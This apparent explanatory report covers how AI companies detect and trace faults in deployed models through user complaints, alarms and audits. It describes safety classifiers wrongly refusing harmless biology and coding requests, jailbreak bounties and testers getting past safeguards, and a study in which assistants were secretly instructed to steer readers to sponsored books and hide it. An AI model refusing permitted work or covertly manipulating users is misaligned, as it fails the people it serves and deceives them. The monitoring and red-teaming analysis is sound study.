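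The company could even detect a fault one-fifth as large, affecting 0.16% of sessions. This fault would add eight complaints a day, too few to notice in the total. But if engineers investigated whenever at least seven complaints in a day mentioned strange characters, they would have about an 87% chance of catching the fault on its first full day, and would investigate a healthy system on fewer than one day in 200.

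Anthropic's experience fits this, though it is only one case. It rolled back the change that caused the strange characters after eight days, while the routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. The comparison makes the eight days look somewhat better than they should, because Anthropic had already begun investigating by late August.

Each extra category adds false alarms. If the company tracked 20 symptoms with that one-in-200 risk, it would get a false alarm about every 11 or 12 days. That is tolerable if someone can check an alarm by reading seven complaints, but less so if every alarm stops the rollout. The categories also need to describe what people saw, such as "wrong alphabet". A category like "bad answer" would group most of the complaints together again.

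The company can then test for some symptoms directly instead of relying on complaints. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the incident. The routing error is harder to test for because it made some answers worse without producing a distinctive symptom. Engineers can still sort vague complaints by model, platform or server if the software records which ones handled each request.

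### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing effort

*better call sol the workhorse*, a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a user's complaint from July 2026 that was much more specific than a report of a bad answer. The user, Lentils, wrote that Sol's "juice values" ("juice" is OpenAI's internal name for reasoning effort) were far lower than on release day. Lentils added that Terra and Luna, the smaller models released with Sol, had kept their old values and now had larger thinking budgets than Sol.

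The other two models served as a rough control, because a general reduction at OpenAI or a mistake in how Lentils read the values would probably have affected all three. The claim also concerned a setting that OpenAI could check, so nobody had to judge whether Sol seemed less intelligent.

OpenAI confirmed part of it. In an update that promised "no nerfing" (weakening), Tibo acknowledged that the company had experimented with changing reasoning effort and said that it had reversed the changes. OpenAI had raised the amount of text that Sol could consider at once from 272,000 to 372,000 tokens, which used up customers' allowances faster than intended. It ran the experiments to find the source of the extra usage.

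So Lentils was right that the setting had changed. The update did not give the size of the change, the number of people affected or the duration. It is unclear whether the complaint helped to end the change. The suspicion that OpenAI was quietly saving money remains unproven but was understandable at the time. Willison (2026) quotes a 12 July announcement in which OpenAI reported intense demand and promised changes that would make Sol "more efficient across the board".

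A chart of total complaints could also have hidden this fault. A model that thinks less answers sooner and uses less of a customer's allowance. Complaints about speed and usage might fall by more than complaints about quality rise, so the total could fall while the answers got worse. Counting complaints separately by symptom would show both changes.

### Automated alarms

A company might prefer to monitor its systems with automatic alarms. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested several such alarms on programs that AI agents had written to play video games or manage simulated online services. They changed the environment, for example by delaying an observation or altering what an action did, and recorded which alarms went off.

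Their general monitor learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and sounded an alarm when a program left that range. A simpler outcome rule sounded an alarm when the program's successes fell below half of their usual average. These were the results for the main set of programs in two games and one service task:

| Alarm | Failures missed | False alarms when nothing changed | Alarms after changes that the program survived |
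|---|---|---|---|
| General monitor | 0–18% | At most 3% | 52–69% |
| Outcome rule | 7–9% | At most 5% | 0–11% |

The general monitor rarely went off when nothing had changed, but after a change it went off for more than half of the programs that were still working. A rollout always involves a change. A new model may write longer answers and use different words without being any worse, and a monitor that reacts to all such differences will keep interrupting the engineers.

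Suppose a company makes 100 changes and five of them cause serious failures. At the rates from Seaquest, one of the games, the general monitor would catch nearly all five but also raise about 66 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would point to a failure. The outcome rule would also catch nearly all five, with about ten false alarms.

The comparison is less favourable to the outcome rule than it looks. Cao and colleagues counted a program as failing only if it kept less than half of its original score, which is close to the rule's own threshold, so the rule was bound to do well. A program that lost 40% of its score still counted as working, and some of the general monitor's "needless" alarms may have been about declines like that. The results changed little when they raised the cutoff to 70%, but a program could still lose 25% of its score and count as working, and a loss that large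 would be disastrous for a coding assistant. The results don't show how well either alarm would detect something like the 3% drop in Claude Code in 2026.

An outcome rule also works only when software can observe the outcome. One of the tasks was to compile a daily report from several apps, and the program could not check whether its report was correct. The researchers could not use the outcome rule for that task, and the general monitor missed 61% of the failures. A coding tool can at least check whether the code passes its tests, but a chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement usually gets no such signal, so the company still depends partly on users to report wrong explanations.

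The first response to an alarm should take little effort, because the alarm may be false. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) is a public notice from 27 October, posted while the company was still working out how "a potential issue" affected users of its services for developers. Posting early lets customers postpone important work and encourages them to send examples. However, once people know the model may be faulty, they will also report ordinary mistakes. Engineers should therefore record when the notice went up and give more weight to the reports that arrived before it.

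## Tracing reports to a cause

Once engineers know that a fault is real, they still have to find its cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter for engineers who keep large services running, describes how they think of possible causes and test them, repeating the process until they find the one responsible. In a major outage, the chapter recommends getting the service working before starting that search. For a language model, that often means a rollback. But a rollback also removes the faulty system engineers need to study, so they should save the logs beforehand and, if possible, keep a copy of the faulty version running where customers can't reach it.

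### The procedure

For a deployed model, the search might go like this:

1. Save the examples, including the text that the company's software added to each conversation and the technical details from the report.
2. Reproduce the fault on the version that the public uses. An internal build may behave differently, as Anthropic found with the idle-session bug.
3. List everything that changed shortly before the reports began, including prompts, classifiers, servers and the way people use the product.
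4. Compare the people who have the fault with those who don't. They may differ in language, app version, hardware or subscription.
5. Test one explanation at a time, changing a single thing and leaving the rest alone.
6. Fix the cause, or undo the change that introduced it.
7. Check that the symptom becomes rarer and that reports of it fall.

Reproducing a fault can take many attempts because a language model's answers vary. If a fault appears in one try out of 400, ten clean attempts are almost no evidence that it is absent. By the rule of three, engineers need about 1,200 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The conversation that went wrong is a much better starting point than a similar one, since it may contain whatever triggered the fault.

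It makes sense to check recent changes first. If 64 changes went out in the two weeks before the complaints began, engineers can undo half of them, see whether the fault remains, and then search the half that contains the cause in the same way. They will find it in six rounds. This method, called bisection, assumes that a single change caused the fault. Google warns that several factors may together cause a failure that none would cause alone. Anthropic's routing error was partly an example of this, because it stayed small until the load-balancing change.

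Sometimes the list of changes doesn't help. In one case at Google, an app slowed almost tenfold on a Saturday, days after the last change to the service it ran on. Other apps on the same service were unaffected, so the engineers could rule out a general fault.

Complaints tend to fade as people lose interest in a subject, even if the fault remains, so a drop in reports doesn't show that a fix worked. If the fault is mild, the company can test the fix by releasing it to half of the affected users for a day or two and comparing how often each half reports the symptom.

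### The Codex investigation

In the autumn of 2025, more and more people complained publicly that OpenAI's Codex had got worse. The complaints grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of trouble in its staff's use or in its main product statistics, but in late October it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time. Tibo and the Codex team published the results on 31 October.

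OpenAI's engineers started with the reports. A new version of the feedback command let them trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had run it. OpenAI also publicised the command so that it would get enough reports from every group of machines to notice if one stood out. With help from users, the engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

OpenAI then moved all its employees, including those outside the Codex team, to the setup that customers used. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags and began removing another 80. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of software on or off for chosen users. Companies use flags to release changes gradually, and the flags can stay in the software long after the rollout ends. Sixty independent flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two customers with the same version of Codex may be using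 different software. Staged rollout makes each change safer, but flags left in place afterwards make later faults harder to trace.

For a week, a small team with no other duties thought up explanations and tested them one by one:

| Suspected cause | How the engineers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in hardware | Evaluations on each type of machine, and a statistical model of user retention | Slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
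| Repeated summaries in long sessions | Evaluations of sessions with several summaries | Performance fell with each one; OpenAI improved the method and added a warning |
| Software that picks tokens | Examination of the software, then comparison with users' reports | A bug that made some answers switch language |
| New versions of the Codex tool | Evaluations of every version from 0.40 onwards | No loss of quality |
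| Prompt changes over two months | Evaluations | No loss of quality |
| Web search | Evaluations | No loss of quality |
| Software that passes requests to the model | Review of more than 100 code changes, and comparison of the tokens sent over several months | Two extra line breaks, which made no difference |

Engineers trained the retention model to predict whether people would keep using Codex from one hour to the next, based on their AI model, software version, operating system, hardware, subscription and the time of day. If people stop sooner when an older machine handles their requests, that machine may be giving worse answers.

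Retention is generally a poor measure of quality, since people also leave when they have finished, and GPT-4o's flattery brought users back. It works better for comparing hardware. Users don't choose which machine answers them and usually don't know which one did, so differences in retention between machines are less likely to come from differences between users. Comparing retention also doesn't require user reports. OpenAI still treated it as supporting evidence and also relied on evaluations of each type of machine.

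### Why answers switched to Korean

The fault in the token-picking software was a small error with a strange effect. When a model's output has to follow a fixed format, for instance because another program will read it, the software can use constrained sampling. This method rules out any token that would break the format and picks from the rest.

OpenAI's version had a bug that produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model normally processed. Tibo does not explain exactly how the sequences went wrong, but a model generates each token based on all the earlier ones, so one odd token can change everything after it. If a Korean word appears in an English sentence, the most likely next word may well be Korean too.

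In the example OpenAI published, Codex explains a piece of code in fluent English, then recommends a change to it in equally fluent Korean. The recommendation is sensible and follows from the explanation, so only the language went wrong. This is a useful clue for an engineer, because a general decline in quality would probably have damaged the reasoning too.

OpenAI found the bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, and later confirmed that it explained users' reports of responses switching languages. Anthropic's foreign-character bug two months earlier looked similar to users but came from a different mistake, so a familiar symptom is only a hint about the cause.

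### No single large cause

The engineers found no large fault that would explain a steady decline in Codex, but their findings don't support the conclusion that users imagined the problem.

Several small faults can feel like one big one. Suppose Codex has ten independent faults that each spoil 0.25% of sessions, or about 2.5% together. Someone with 20 sessions a week would have a 40% chance of meeting at least one of them, compared with 5% if there were only one fault. Her colleagues would meet different faults and describe different symptoms, so they would agree only that Codex had got worse.

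Customers were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and a growing share of sessions ran long enough for Codex to replace the earlier conversation with a summary. OpenAI's evaluations showed that quality fell as the summaries accumulated. A developer whose project had grown since the summer could therefore get worse results from the same model.

Users also said that tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved, but in a few sessions that users sent in, the model kept retrying a task and allowing more time on each attempt. OpenAI attributed this to the persistence it had deliberately given GPT-5-Codex.

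Another possible explanation is that the investigation missed something, as it did in at least one case. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a fault that reached customers on 1 October 2025 and lasted until the following January. When Codex runs a program on someone's computer, the program should inherit that person's settings, including where to find fast mathematical libraries. A new security measure deleted some of those settings as Codex started up, before most of its logging began. The programs still worked, but some used much slower libraries. In one test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71 seconds.

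In the note accompanying its fix, OpenAI confirms that deleting the settings could slow programs significantly, and says it had introduced the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

OpenAI had run evaluations on every version since 0.40, but they missed the fault introduced in 0.43, probably because the test machines didn't depend on the deleted settings. Moving staff to the public version would have exposed the fault only to those who had the right libraries installed. johnzfitch, who had a different kind of computer, found it by following the same procedure as OpenAI. This involved noticing that several people had reported vanishing settings, matching those reports to a code change, and writing a short test that displayed the settings from inside Codex.

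This fault can't have caused complaints from September, and it slowed programs without directly making the model's answers worse. It may have caused some of the retries, since a program running 11 times too slowly will often exceed its time limit. Neither account includes the number of people it affected.

OpenAI did not publish a count of reports before and after its repairs. A simple count would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI had just made reporting easier and asked users to report more. Complaints continue with later models in an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*. A few unhappy users would post such complaints about any product, so the thread is very weak evidence that the repairs failed.

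### A ratio from drug safety

OpenAI wanted enough reports to notice when one kind of hardware stood out. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because doctors and patients don't report most suspected side effects of medicines on sale. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched thoroughly for side effects and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not been reported. Across five hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median was 95%. An AI company shouldn't assume that users will report a fault just because it is serious.

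Regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they can't work out how often it causes a given side effect. They can ask whether that side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about the drug. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the standard calculation, the proportional reporting ratio:

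> reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the side effect for the drug in question, and *b* is the number of all other reports about that drug. *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for all other drugs.

The same sum works for software. Suppose a company receives 2,000 reports and suspects that a new version of its app makes the model switch language:

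| | Reports of switched language | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the app | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other versions | 32 | 1,568 | 1,600 |

Switched language makes up 10% of the reports from the new version and 2% of all other reports, so the ratio is 5. Cutroneo and colleagues give a common rule that a result deserves attention if it has at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and here it is about 57.

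The ratio is useful because it stays the same when users become more likely to report every kind of fault. If users of the new version became twice as likely to report any fault, the company would have 80 reports of switched language out of 800, which is still 10%.

The ratio is misleading when something changes how readily users report one kind of fault but not others. If a screenshot of a Korean answer from the new version spreads online, users of that version will start reporting stray foreign words they would have ignored before, and the ratio will rise even though the fault is no more common. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio over time to see whether it rose after the publicity.

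A large number of unrelated complaints can have the opposite effect. If a billing error adds 1,600 reports from the new version, switched language will account for 40 of 2,000, or 2%. The ratio falls to 1, which hides the fault even though users are still getting answers in the wrong language. Engineers can make the fault visible again by recalculating the ratio without the billing reports.

False alarms also add up as a company makes more comparisons. Checking 20 symptoms against 50 combinations of hardware and software takes 1,000 comparisons, and a one-in-40 risk of a false alarm in each would produce about 25 false leads. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a first screen, and somebody then has to read the reports. The ratio can suggest a cause but can't prove one, and a ratio of 5 does not mean that the fault is five times as common.

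AI companies have an advantage over drug regulators in tracing reports to a cause. According to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*, disproportionality analysis can't measure the actual risk of a drug because the number of people exposed to it is unknown. A company that runs its own model knows how many sessions each version handled, so it can calculate reports per session. It can also find some problems without user reports by searching the model's answers.

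### The goblins

OpenAI was able to trace ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" to a cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. It says the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

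With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became common enough for both users and staff to notice the increase. OpenAI investigated again, and this time it found that the goblins were concentrated in answers that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities people could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the goblins.

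If a million answers contained 1,000 mentions of goblins, the 25,000 Nerdy answers would contain 667 of them, or about 27 per 1,000 answers. The other 975,000 would contain 333, or about 0.34 per 1,000, so the Nerdy rate is about 78 times as high. Unlike the reporting ratio for drugs, this compares real rates, because OpenAI had counted all the answers, not just those that users complained about.

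Even a ratio of 78 doesn't establish the cause. People who choose a nerdy personality may play more fantasy games and ask more questions about goblins. Drug researchers have the same problem when patients with diabetes develop pancreatitis. Cutroneo and colleagues note that diabetes itself raises the risk, which can make a diabetes drug appear to be the cause.

OpenAI got around this by looking at how it had trained the model. It used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the score, the figure should have been around half. The fantasy players can't account for this result, because each comparison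 was between answers to the same task.

The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of all mentions came from other answers. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The model uses the same weights for every personality, so a habit learned under one prompt can easily appear under another.

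Reused training data probably spread the habit further. Earlier models wrote some of the example answers that OpenAI uses for fine-tuning. Once a model had learned to mention goblins, some of its answers that mentioned them became examples, and the next round of training made the habit stronger. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

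This explanation is convincing, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test of it, which would be to retrain the model with only the suspect part of the reward removed. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test with other habits. Two judge models with different preferences scored the same answers. In one case, one judge preferred elephants and the other tigers. The researchers split one judge's reward into the average of the two scores and a remainder, which came from the difference between the judges. For example, if the judges gave 0.8 and 0.6, the first judge's reward of 0.8 would split into a shared 0.7 and a remainder of 0.1.

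The new model picked up the judge's preference when the researchers trained it on the full reward, but not in either of the two setups where they trained it on the shared part alone. The rest of the reward accounted for only a few per cent of the variation, so a slight bias in a reward can evidently be enough to give a model a habit. The effects can also be fragile, and one vanished when the researchers reworded the sentence describing the preference. The experiment makes OpenAI's account more plausible but can't show what happened inside GPT-5.4.

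### A habit that grows slowly

Staged rollouts usually compare a new model with the one before it, so a behavior that becomes slightly more common with each release can go unnoticed every time. Suppose a phrase appears in ten answers out of 10,000 and each release makes it 30% more common. A company that investigates only increases of 50% or more will never investigate this one. After six releases, the phrase will appear in 48 answers out of 10,000, nearly five times as many as at the start. If the company had compared each release with the original model, it would have noticed the increase at the second release, when it reached 69%.

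Drug trials have the same weakness. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine treatments, explains that researchers often test a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If they test drug B against A and then C against B, small losses can add up unnoticed, a problem known as bio-creep. The paper recommends basing the permitted loss partly on older trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo.

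An AI company can keep an old model for the same purpose and give it the same prompts as each new one. Comparing the new model's live traffic with records from a year ago would be less reliable, because people ask about different things now. The old model also has to predate the problem. If a company had started its comparisons with GPT-5.4, the goblins would already have seemed normal.

Slow growth only partly explains why OpenAI took so long. Use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after one release, and a comparison with the previous version would have revealed the rise immediately if anyone had been counting. Nobody had a reason to count until a researcher happened to notice a few uses. Even after OpenAI had the figure, the habit seemed harmless because the word was still rare.

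OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's staff noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex.

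A rollback would not have helped, because the previous model also had the habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt to suppress the mentions, but the habit remained in the model's weights. In its account of 29 April, OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

That was a reasonable stopgap for a harmless tic. But a more serious habit could spread the same way, and the company might already be training the next model on the current one's answers when the first convincing reports arrived. If the company recorded which model wrote each training example, engineers could find and remove the affected examples before another model learned from them.

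## Handling complaints about refusals

Users notice almost every refusal but usually can't tell why it happened. The model may have declined because of its training or a line in the system prompt. A safety classifier may have blocked the request, the account may lack access to a feature, or a server may have failed. The refusal may also be what the company intended.

### Finding out what refused

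Each possible source leaves different evidence:

| Source of the refusal | What the technical record shows | How engineers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | A normal, finished answer that declines | The refusal remains when they remove the system prompt |
| System prompt | A normal, finished answer that declines | The refusal disappears when they remove the system prompt |
| Safety classifier | A refusal code, usually with a category | A model without that classifier answers the same request |
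| Account restriction | A permission error | The request works from another account |
| Server fault or usage limit | An error code | The request works later |

Developers who connect their software to Claude get part of this record automatically. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the server returns a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. It usually adds a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". Usage limits and server faults come back as errors instead. If another model takes over, the response includes its name and a list of each attempt.

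After such a fallback, the server stores the choice for about an hour and can send later messages in that conversation straight to the weaker model, with no new refusal. A user may therefore get 20 weaker answers from one mistaken block, and an engineer who replays the request in the same conversation may be testing the wrong model.

A careful check of a complaint might go like this:

1. Record which layer refused and which model answered.
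2. Save everything the system read. Fable's checks also cover memory, files, search results and connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.
3. Replay the request several times in new conversations, and send it to a model without the classifier as a control.
4. If the block persists, remove the background text piece by piece until it stops.
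5. Compare the request with the company's written policy to see whether the block was intended.

Replaying a refused request once isn't enough to check a complaint. In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a discussion on LessWrong, a user describes a cybersecurity block during an ordinary conversation about debugging. The user opened a new chat, explained what had happened and got help. The classifier may have been inconsistent, or the new wording may have made the difference.

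Background text may also explain a strange complaint about Fable 5. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reports that Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, was switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every Claude Code session. In one session he had typed only "hello!". According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a post by the code-review software company Hyrax, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to text that Claude Code sends with every request, including the names of his connected tools, one of which contained the words "Global Burden of Disease". He was working from outside the system, but disconnecting the tools and typing "hello!" again would be an easy way to test his explanation.

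### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with broad classifiers to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and the company said users would see a notice each time.

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Claburn asked the company to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer, so outsiders couldn't tell how many blocks were wrong.

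*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was answering them. Fallback rates also varied widely around the average depending on the kind of work, and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

Complaints arrived within a day. An immunologist found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology safeguard, and another user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job in software security. A small outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, then put 120 harmless exam questions to both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8:

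| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered every question, which is good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers caused the blocks. The test's author concludes that the biology classifier was harsher on schoolwork than on virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

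One blocked question, about natural selection in giraffes, was plainly harmless. Anthropic had announced that most biology requests would fall back, so an engineer who closed the complaint as "working as intended" would be right about the software. The complaint would still be useful evidence that the policy blocked harmless questions.

Anthropic's tests before launch had shown little sign of the problem. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model declined 0.01% of acceptable requests when developers used it without a system prompt, and 0.49% on the Claude website. The test used prompts on sensitive subjects such as child safety, so it would not have included a question about giraffes. It also counted a refusal only when the model declined to engage with a request, so a fallback answer from Opus 4.8 probably didn't count.

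Anthropic soon acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict. On 11 June it asked users to report mistaken blocks through Claude Code's feedback command, a thumbs-down on the fallback answer or an appeal form. It also promised to make its hidden limits on help with AI research visible, and warned that this would lead to more false positives because people can probe visible safeguards.

The biology safeguards took longer. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. It announced the result on 7 August, 59 days after launch, though Fable 5 had been offline for more than two weeks of that time. Biology fallbacks fell by 85%, which mostly helped students, people with everyday health questions, and doctors with clinical questions. Requests about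 virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less.

### Why a small error rate brings many complaints

Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the others:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
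|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | About 20,000 |
| Answered | 10 | About 9,979,000 |

The classifier allows 99.8% of harmless requests, but about 95% of its blocks are mistakes because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. If users report 2% of the mistaken blocks, the company gets 400 complaints a day.

The share of users affected by mistakes can be very different from the share of requests affected. Suppose the ten million requests come from 500,000 people who each send 20 a day. If the mistakes are spread at random, about 4% of users encounter one on any given day, and about 70% do within a month. But the same number of mistakes could all affect 1% of users, who would have a fifth of their requests blocked while everybody else has none blocked by mistake.

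Fable 5's mistakes were probably closer to the second pattern. A historian could use it for weeks without a fallback, while Famulare got one in nearly every session. The average can be below 5% even when the product is almost useless to a biology teacher, so a company should count mistaken blocks per user as well as per request or session, and look separately at the users with the most.

### Complaints about only one kind of mistake

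The ten harmful requests that the model answered in the example could matter far more than the 400 complaints, but nobody will report them, because someone who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to tell the company. If engineers loosened the classifier whenever complaints rose, and took silence as proof that the change was safe, they would eventually have no safeguard left.

Some complaints may also be dishonest. Anthropic says that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and they could report a correct block as a mistake. Engineers should check reports before using them to retrain a classifier.

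Evidence about missed harmful requests has to come from people who look for them. Before Fable 5's launch, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took only a few hours to find a way to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. By 5 June, participants had made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two of them succeeded on one task each, and nobody found a method that worked across tasks.

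A publicised safeguard failure can push a company to tighten its restrictions. After Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, and because weaker models could find the same software flaws, users may have had more interruptions for little extra safety. Tightening the rules was understandable after a government order had taken the product offline, but a company can't determine the right limit from political pressure or the number of complaints.

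### The case for starting strict

Anthropic argues that without broad biology safeguards, it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, similarly argues that people would then have been using Opus all the time instead of in 5% of sessions. That is a strong argument for a programmer who rarely triggers a block. Biologists gained much less from the launch, although they could still use Opus as before.

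Starting strict also makes mistakes easier to learn from. Users will tell a company within hours if it blocks too much, but it may not find out that it blocks too little until somebody has done serious harm. A rollback at that point can't take back instructions that a person has already read.

The strict start still causes problems for users. In Claude's apps, a conversation stays on Opus after a fallback unless the user switches back. In the exam test, which ran through Claude Code, blocked questions produced an error, and the test's author warns that one error can stop a larger automated job. Anthropic now also charges developers for biology requests that it refuses before any answer begins, to discourage people from probing the safeguards. It says false positives are low in that category, but a researcher whose harmless request is refused this way still has to pay for it.

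These drawbacks are easier to justify if the strict period is short. A company that launches with broad safeguards should name the groups it expects to block wrongly, measure how often it blocks them, and assign people to fix the problem.

### What to test before loosening

Before a company loosens a safeguard, it needs to measure how often the safeguard misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes such tests for cybersecurity. Anthropic checked how many harmful examples the classifiers caught, and the classifiers reached the top of the test's scale. It also sampled real cybersecurity conversations with two older Opus models, had a model pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many of those each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly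 fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Using conversations with older models made sense because people whom Fable 5 had repeatedly blocked may have stopped asking it such questions.

Anthropic also changed which cybersecurity tasks the model may do. Fable 5.1 may look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search. Anthropic estimated that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, as quoted by Logan Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell.

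By the rule of three, a classifier that catches all 300 harmful examples in a test could still miss 1% of similar requests. Attackers will also look for requests unlike those in the test, and they can try again after each block. The company therefore needs outside testers to attack the loosened version before release.

For the August biology update, Anthropic published how much fallbacks fell, but not what share of harmful requests the new classifier catches. It said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. There may be good security reasons for withholding the number, but without it outsiders cannot weigh the convenience users gained against the risk the change added.

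A company can also run the old and new classifiers on the same saved requests and have experts read a sample of those that only the old one blocked, to see what the change would let through. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, so it could make this comparison.

A staged rollout works much better for tightening a safeguard than for loosening one. If a company tightens a classifier for 1% of users, those whose legitimate requests are now refused will soon complain. If it loosens the classifier instead, those users probably won't complain, whether or not the change is safe, and a longer trial will help only if somebody examines the requests the model has started to answer.

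## What users fail to notice

Users may never notice bad advice if it comes in a friendly, confident tone, although they notice a refusal immediately. Researchers have studied how often people miss bad advice by giving them assistants secretly instructed to work against them.

### Steering readers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books on display "sponsored". Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers then surveyed participants on whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had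 favoured.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books named by those who reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Assistant told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |
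| Assistant told to promote them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels for the user | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |

When the assistant promoted the sponsored books without hiding it, most people chose one, but only 22.3% reported any bias. When it had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they steered people.

Even these figures probably overstate how many people noticed the steering. The search page and the neutral assistant also put sponsored books first. This had little effect on what people chose, but about 11% of people in those two groups reported bias. When search page users named the favoured books, they did little better than a random guess, which would be right 20% of the time. If about 11% of people report bias whatever the assistant does, open steering added about 12 percentage points and hidden steering added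 about four, which could be chance. At those rates, a company would need a rollout stage three times as large to get as many reports about hidden steering as about open steering.

Hiding the steering also weakened it. Open steering raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral assistant, while hidden steering raised it by 14. To seem impartial, the models made fewer personal appeals and described the other books more fully. The hidden steering test took place two weeks after the open one, with different people, but the change of dates is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

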